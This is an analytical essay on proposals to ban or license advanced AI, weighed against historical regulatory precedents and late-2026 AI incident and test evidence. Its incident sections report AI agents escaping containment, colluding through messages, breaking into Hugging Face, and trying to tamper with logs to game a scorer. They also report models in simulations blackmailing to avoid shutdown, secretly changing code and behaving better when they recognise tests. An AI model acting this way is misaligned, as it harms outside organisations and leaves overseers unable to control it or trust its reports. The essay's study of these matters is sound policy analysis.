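The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 800 prominent people signed, including Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, who also argues for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before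 It's Too Late*.

These conditions closely resemble the ones the National Academies set in 2002 for reconsidering a ban on human cloning, which also combined evidence of safety with public agreement. But the cloning panel described the animal results it would want to see, while the Statement specifies no test of safety and nobody to judge whether scientists agree. That is normal for a short public appeal, but it leaves unclear how many dissenting scientists could keep the ban in place.

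A bill that two American legislators unveiled in September 2026 is far more detailed. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that meets either of these tests:

- it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or people could easily modify it to do so;
- it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

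The first test is much wider than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system only has to match people. Officials could plausibly apply it to models already on sale. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to provide uplift in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. (Uplift is how much access to a model improves someone's success at a dangerous task, compared with other resources.)

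The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while development of other advanced AI would pause until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up a review process. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. The pause would end once the rules and review process were in place, regardless of any new evidence about the danger. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

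Sanders argued that if the industry's own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them continue. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. These people know the systems well, so their worry is some evidence of risk, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is. The bill is unlikely to pass. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants tighter regulation, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

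Shortly beforehand, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced a similar bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage British security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It would create criminal offences, restrict the precursors of such systems, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

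Legislators don't have to meet a standard of proof before they vote for a ban, but prosecutors enforcing it normally have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Under Sobel's definition, they might have to prove that a system could defeat the authorities before it had tried. The gain-of-function rules caused a similar problem because they defined forbidden experiments by their results. Precursors are easier to test for, which is a good reason to include them, but a ban on any model that can deceive people would probably cover many ordinary models.

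### Licensing and blocking

Other American proposals would let companies keep developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) but give the government a way to stop a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. He had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that developers were already losing control of AI agents. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares his bill with two others in Congress. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a confidential draft by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

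| Proposal | Government's power | Who tests models | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Must approve an advanced model before release | Independent organizations | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sets safety standards and can block release | Government evaluators inside companies | The model must first meet the standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent organizations | Release probably goes ahead |
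| Anthropic's draft | Can ask a court to block a model | Evaluators who certify themselves | Release goes ahead |

Licensing and blocking can therefore lead to opposite results on the same evidence, just as the outcome for the widow in *Greenwich Collieries* depended on whether the "true doubt" rule applied. The difference matters most for a new kind of model, because people have little experience with it.

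Anthropic's draft also sets a high standard of proof. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used the same casualty and damage figures, but *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan's office, 2026) required only a "foreseeable and material risk". If a model could help someone make a weapon over a year, for example, the risk would be material as soon as the model was released, but a judge might not call it imminent.

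*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal court would decide every question "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. That test is harder to meet than the substantial-evidence standard, which EPA failed to meet in the 1991 asbestos case.

The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell judges to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This slightly overstates the gap, since the government would already have had to prove a catastrophic risk. But the draft should still tell judges to weigh that harm against the harm of blocking the model.

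A reasonable argument for putting the burden on the government is that officials who can refuse a licence may hold back useful models to avoid blame, or use their power against a company they dislike. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly to protect itself from an administration that had targeted it. A right of appeal would also guard against such abuse, and would not require a dangerous model to stay available during the appeal. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws and suggested that later proposals would address other complaints.

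Unlike the other three, the SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow officials to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost at once.

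### OpenAI's capability limits

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed on 30 November 2026 that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep people in charge while continuing to build more capable AI, which the company considers imperative. Developers would bear the burden of proof, as in a licensing scheme, but under an agreement among companies rather than a law.

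Altman and Brockman's idea broadly resembles the 1976 NIH rules on recombinant DNA, but NIH specified the containment that each kind of experiment needed and could cut off a laboratory's grants. Their idea still needs an enforcer and an agreed test of what safeguards are sufficient. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair if companies can move a threshold whenever they reach it, but too harsh if the thresholds stay fixed until someone proves the safeguards work.

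OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. Suppose a passage has N words, and the model gave the word that actually came next at each point a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on. Then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. At 20%, the perplexity would be 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

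Perplexity is a questionable measure of danger because companies also improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it any better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous. A threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities would largely avoid this problem.

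### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 paper by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the evidence of risk meets a high standard. It called for research into marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Governor Gavin Newsom of California similarly said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence when he vetoed a safety bill that year. Members of Congress had told him there was little evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties.

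Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also find it easier to study a model's answers in a laboratory than its effects on society. And a record without accidents can mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

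The same paper argues that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later said that a demand for scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors of Bommasani's article had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. The article later acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations, but did not list them.

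Tobacco's history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is always wrong. By 1965 researchers had linked smoking to many deaths, whereas the worst AI risks are still predictions. CFCs before 1985 are a closer comparison, and industry then had some good arguments for waiting. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the article more carefully, but they don't refute it.

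Not all AI companies have behaved like tobacco companies, and by September 2026 the heads of several were asking for regulation. But Anthropic's draft suggests that a company can want regulation and still want a high standard of proof before officials may stop its models.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 public comments submitted to American regulators on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence, and those from universities, government bodies and civil society cited more research and law. The study offers little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material through public comments. But counting citations can't settle the main worry of Casper and colleagues, which was about what research gets done and published.

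Disclosure of AI incidents is still a problem. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI took responsibility, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). That September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies complained in a letter to the Senate that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government standards.

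The two sides of the academic dispute agree more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for instance by making them register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence with little downside. Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard of evidence only to highly committal policies, and they also favoured incident reporting.

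The case against "evidence-based" delay supports disclosure rules much more directly than it supports a ban, because a ban is about as substantive as a rule can be. One such measure already before Congress is a bill that, according to Whitesides's office, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how well AI systems can develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development.

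### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or aren't needed. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm, which by then may be hard to reverse.

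Regulators of CFCs also had to choose between acting and waiting for more evidence, but they had time for several rounds of research because the expected damage grew slowly. Waiting is less useful when a technology changes substantially between studies, and it is no use if the first clear evidence of harm would be a catastrophe.

The dilemma is easier to manage when mistakes do little harm. An unnecessary reporting rule creates some needless paperwork, but an unnecessary ban on advanced AI could delay medical treatments and other benefits for years. Governments can also decide in advance which findings would trigger which restrictions, so they don't have to restart the debate after each worrying result. The scheduled reviews of the Montreal Protocol did something like this. Setting such triggers depends on tests that reveal a danger before it causes harm, and on developers letting outsiders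 run them.

### Is a ban premature?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He later compared trying to control superintelligence with trying to make long-distance jet travel safe in 1925, before the jet engine existed. He argues that engineers make a technology safe by working on actual designs. He also argues that language models will not lead to superintelligence, because language is only a small part of intelligence.

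Progress since 2023 has made it harder to treat language models as a dead end, although it hasn't shown that they will exceed people at everything. Even if LeCun is right, his argument counts against some bans much more than others. If superintelligence is far away and needs a different kind of design, a narrow ban on it would do little harm today and leave current products alone. It could do harm later if it stopped research that might show how to build such systems safely. His objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill, because its definition and its pause could affect models that people already use.

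In January 2026, Lord Hunt raised the idea of an international moratorium in the House of Lords (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or 20 years, and that "evidence-based foresight" should guide action. She said existing regulators would deal with most AI where people use it, and the government's AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, would go on studying the risks. She didn't call a moratorium premature or say directly whether the government would propose one.

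Earlier in the debate, Lord Clement-Jones had argued that a government can't regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator, because by then it has lost control. This is a strong objection to relying only on rules about use. But it holds only if such a system would arrive too suddenly for the institute's tests to give warning, or if ministers would ignore the warning. The second is a real possibility, since companies submit to the tests voluntarily and the institute has no power to stop a release.

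Hunt, who opened the debate, defended early action with a British precedent. In the 1980s a committee under Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. By his account, scientists could then keep embryos alive for only two days. Such a rule is easiest to agree on before anyone would gain from breaking it, as with mirror bacteria. But the embryo rule was simple to check and did not restrict anything researchers could do at the time. Nobody has yet found an equally clear line for AI, and several companies openly aim to build superintelligence.

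Browne places the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, found this extraordinarily unlikely, and went ahead. He points out that nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence, and thinks developers should not proceed until someone has. The comparison illustrates the principle well, but the physicists could rely on well-understood equations. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so nobody could meet Browne's standard now, and the moratorium would be a ban in practice.

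Several peers who took the danger seriously still opposed a moratorium or thought it unrealistic. Lord Tarassenko considered it unenforceable. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, given President Trump's opposition. Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would carry on while Britain stopped. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so the objection to Britain stopping alone does not apply to his proposal. But Markham also argued that AI development is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. If so, even a treaty might remove only a small share of the risk (a low value of e in break-even terms), and stronger evidence of danger would not increase that share.

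## AI incidents and test results measured against past thresholds

Much of the dispute over banning AI is about events that haven't happened. But by late 2026, AI models had broken into real computer systems without anyone asking them to. Researchers had also tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, how models behave in staged crises, and how quickly their abilities grow. Each kind of evidence has a counterpart in the earlier disputes, and comparing the two gives some idea of how far the AI evidence could go towards justifying a halt.

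### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and gave them fewer safeguards than its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but the agents left each other messages on an internal system, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

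OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at the company. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

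The known harm was modest for an intrusion of this size. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. But the company missed several chances to stop the agents:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet |
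| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | After the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident; testing later resumed |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face peaked |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
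| 21 July | OpenAI said so publicly |

OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The outside reviewers give a more troubling account. Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to produce the required answers within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept those answers as honest work, including by trying to tamper with the logs of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check they were trying to pass.

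A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is probably right but not very reassuring, because hundreds of agents were willing to break into Hugging Face and deceive their supervisors for a better score. Some wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and refused to take part, while others noted that it was probably unauthorized and carried on.

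OpenAI asked the reviewers to analyse only one week, 7 to 13 July. There were far too many messages for the three reviewers to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to look for patterns, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models under investigation. This matters more for conclusions about why the agents acted as they did than for the basic facts, which Hugging Face's own records also support.

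### How often does this happen?

OpenAI's case was the largest of several. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models entered other organizations' systems during security tests. A partner had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. Meta also reported an incident.

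In the fifth case involving Claude, Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The institute's result is about one run in five. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only its four known incidents, or fewer than one in 100 million. But most of those transcripts came from work that gave a model little opportunity to attack anybody, while the institute had asked a model with its cyber safeguards removed to break into something. Neither figure measures how often an agent would do this in ordinary use. Lipsitch and Fouchier similarly disagreed about which laboratory records to count.

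According to the advocate Nathan Calvin's list of complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back. The mistaken connection explains how Claude reached real systems, but not why the model exceeded its task in the institute's nine runs, where the connection was intentional.

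### The laboratory accidents of 2014

The closest counterpart to what happened at OpenAI is the pair of accidents at the CDC in 2014, involving anthrax and bird flu. OpenAI and the CDC are both leading laboratories that lost control of something dangerous without noticing, and nobody is known to have been physically hurt in either case. Both also had better safeguards that they weren't using at the time, high containment at the CDC and reasoning monitors at OpenAI.

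The AI evidence bears more directly on the abilities that worry people who want a ban. At OpenAI, the agents themselves found the way out and coordinated the attack, whereas the CDC accidents came from human error and provided little evidence about gain-of-function experiments. But the AI evidence is weaker on potential harm, because everyone knew that anthrax could kill, while the agents were trying to get a test score and did limited damage.

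The breach was not a complete surprise either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had examined the agents that four leading companies used internally. Its main finding, as summarized in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without permission. Because this warning came before the breach, it is better evidence of understanding than an explanation given afterwards.

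This evidence meets the 2014 standard for a narrow pause. The equivalent of that year's funding pause would be to stop training and testing the most capable agents until someone had checked their containment. OpenAI did part of this voluntarily by pausing one kind of training on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But OpenAI also decided for itself what evidence would be enough to resume.

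A longer ban would need stronger evidence, because the breach happened under conditions that a company can change. OpenAI found that its production setup and instructions could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold on the same test. If outside testers got similar results with more capable models, the incident would mainly support rules on testing and monitoring. The researchers in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough. Their case would be much stronger if agents escaped while the normal safeguards were running, or kept their access after people tried to remove them. Serious damage to a hospital or a power grid would be stronger evidence still, because it would be demonstrated harm rather than a near miss.

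### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

People could also use AI to cause harm on purpose. The best public test of this risk in biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices either got help from AI models or relied on the internet as they worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

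This is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of that time, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial of this size would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times.

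How much such a figure matters depends on the existing risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone without AI carries out a biological attack. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 would add 0.4 percentage points, and multiplying it by 2.6 would add 1.6. A ban on AI could remove only the added risk. The trial doesn't measure the risk of an attack, with or without AI, because an attack requires much more than completing a laboratory task, but it is the right kind of evidence for estimating what AI contributes.

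The larger problem is age. The companies' later risk ratings suggest that the trial no longer describes the best models:

- **Biology, known weapons.** In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its lower danger threshold, which concerns help with chemical or biological weapons that already exist.
- **Biology, novel weapons.** In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.
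- **Cyberattacks.** OpenAI warned in August that its Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities".

A rating is a decision about precautions, and a company may treat a model as dangerous because it can't show that it isn't. Ratings are therefore weaker evidence than a trial with published results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company's strict biological filters are a response to "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and that it has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons (Mowshowitz reprints the statement). He is in a position to know, and the filters cost his company money, but outsiders need the design and numbers of those trials to compare them with the trial by Hong and colleagues.

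There is less doubt about what the models can do in cyberattacks, because the agents at OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in real software and used them. How much this helps criminals compared with defenders is still uncertain, since defenders can use similar models to find and fix flaws first.

### Compared with the polyoma experiments

Like the polyoma experiments on mice, the trial tested a safe version of what people feared and found little effect. The mouse result was far more decisive, since the effect was so small that no reasonable measurement error could have changed the conclusion. It also stayed relevant because the virus was the same in 1985 as in 1979, whereas companies may replace the models in an AI trial before the paper comes out.

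To match the polyoma results, researchers would have to repeat the trial with each generation of models, switch off the filters, recruit more people, and include some trained biologists, who may be better able to use the advice. If several such trials found little difference, they would greatly weaken the biological case for a ban. A large and consistent rise in the number of people finishing the whole sequence would show, as the ferret experiments on bird flu did, that the dangerous ability exists, but not that anyone will use it.

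Even that result would support stricter access before it supported a ban. A company can block biological questions or check who is asking, which might remove much of the risk. The court in the asbestos case wanted EPA to study milder options like these. These restrictions work poorly for models that anyone can download and modify, so strong evidence of uplift would count most heavily against releasing those models.

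### Alignment tests and the animal cloning data

A model is aligned if it does what the people responsible for it intend. Nobody knows how to measure this directly, so companies assess it by combining tests, monitoring and argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

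METR's best guess was that the new rating was right. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based that agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

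The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. It deserves some credit for that, but the criticism is serious. The argument from limited capabilities also gets weaker with every new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on it in part. In June 2026, METR's tests could no longer put an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do, although METR (2026) still thought the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

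In 2025 researchers reported that, in a simulation, models from several companies would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A 2026 update by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues adds simulations in which models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. These cases prove that such behaviour is possible, but they don't show how common it is, because the experimenters were looking for failures and reported the interesting ones.

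Training can improve a model's behaviour, sometimes even in situations the training didn't cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but made no difference to the results of separate audits, so a good test score doesn't show that good behaviour has carried over to new situations.

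Animal cloning is the closest precedent for judging a danger by testing substitutes for the real case. The National Academies panel could rely on animal results because they were bad in every species, whoever did the work, and because deaths were easy to recognize. AI simulations have produced failures in models from several companies, but nothing close to a consistent failure rate. The nearest is the British institute's finding of failures in nine of 43 runs, which covers only one model on one kind of task.

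The evidence would match the cloning data if outside testers chose the scenarios in advance, found frequent dangerous behaviour in every company's models, and kept finding it after the companies tried to train it away. Low failure rates on the same tests would weaken the case for a ban, as long as the models behaved equally well in real use. Testers are some way from being able to run such a comparison. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

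### When models recognize a test

A model that realizes it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, a problem that doesn't arise when a vet checks a cloned calf for heart defects. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that this might be weakening the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

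A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous one that doesn't recognize the test passes 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is:

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 2.3%

The test has reduced the risk by more than three-quarters. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognizes the test nine times out of ten and always behaves well when it does. It then passes 92% of the time (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the calculation becomes:

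(0.10 × 0.92) / (0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7%

This problem weakens evidence that models are safe much more than evidence that they are dangerous, because passing a test now provides almost no information, while failing one is still informative.

Conversely, a model may do things it would otherwise refuse to do if it believes nothing is real. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. Some failures in staged scenarios may happen for the same reason, so critics can fairly ask whether a model that blackmails a fictional manager would blackmail a real one. Even if it would not, the incidents suggest that a model can still do real damage when it mistakes the real world for a test.

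Evidence from large numbers of real transcripts avoids some of these difficulties, because a model is less likely to detect signs of a test in ordinary use. But this evidence can't establish how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet, such as a chance to disable its own monitoring, and a ban would be meant to prevent that kind of situation.

### Why faster progress is not harm

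METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

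The figure has known weaknesses. By January, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest, and the trend depended somewhat on the choice of tasks. Most of the tasks are also software problems with answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

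The main reason for caution about using time horizons to justify a ban is that nobody has an accepted model for turning a time horizon into a probability of catastrophe. An AI system that can do a week's programming may do only what its user wants. In the 1980s, the growth of CFC production wasn't evidence of ozone loss either, but it mattered in the Montreal Protocol negotiations because chemists had a mechanism that connected production with damage, and models that estimated how much damage it would cause.

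Rapid growth in AI capability leaves less time for research. It also undermines the reassurance in METR's October review. If the risk is low mainly because capability is limited, rapid growth is a reason to expect the risk to rise unless safeguards improve as quickly.

The evidence would be closer to the CFC case if more capable models were shown to behave more dangerously. OpenAI found a hint of this when unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the breach. But this was one run at one company, and the training had sometimes rewarded the agents for similar tricks, so the cause may have been bad incentives rather than greater ability. Growth in capability would start to count as a forecast of harm if the same pattern appeared in many models from different companies, and would count for much less if more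 capable models turned out to break rules less often.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Some researchers worry most about AI's ability to build better AI. If AI does much of this work, progress could accelerate until people no longer have time to test one model before the next arrives. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

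Anthropic had set itself a threshold in advance for AI speeding up AI research. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

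Cotra may well be right, though a range of 1.3 to 3 can't settle whether the true figure is above 2. The dispute illustrates the difficulty of having a company write its own threshold and decide when it has reached it, as Anthropic does. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this difficulty because no CFC maker decided whether the ozone readings were bad enough. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

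By November METR had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors develop AI faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing such details might speed up the development that causes concern. But the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement, and METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator basing a ban on these findings would need to see the evidence, and so would a court reviewing the ban.

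## Expert forecasts and theoretical arguments about AI catastrophe

Tests on today's models can't measure the probability of a catastrophe that only a future system could cause, so both sides of the debate turn to expert forecasts and theory. Neither demonstrates harm, but the United States banned CFC sprays on the basis of a theory, and scientists paused recombinant DNA experiments over expert concerns.

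### What AI researchers expect

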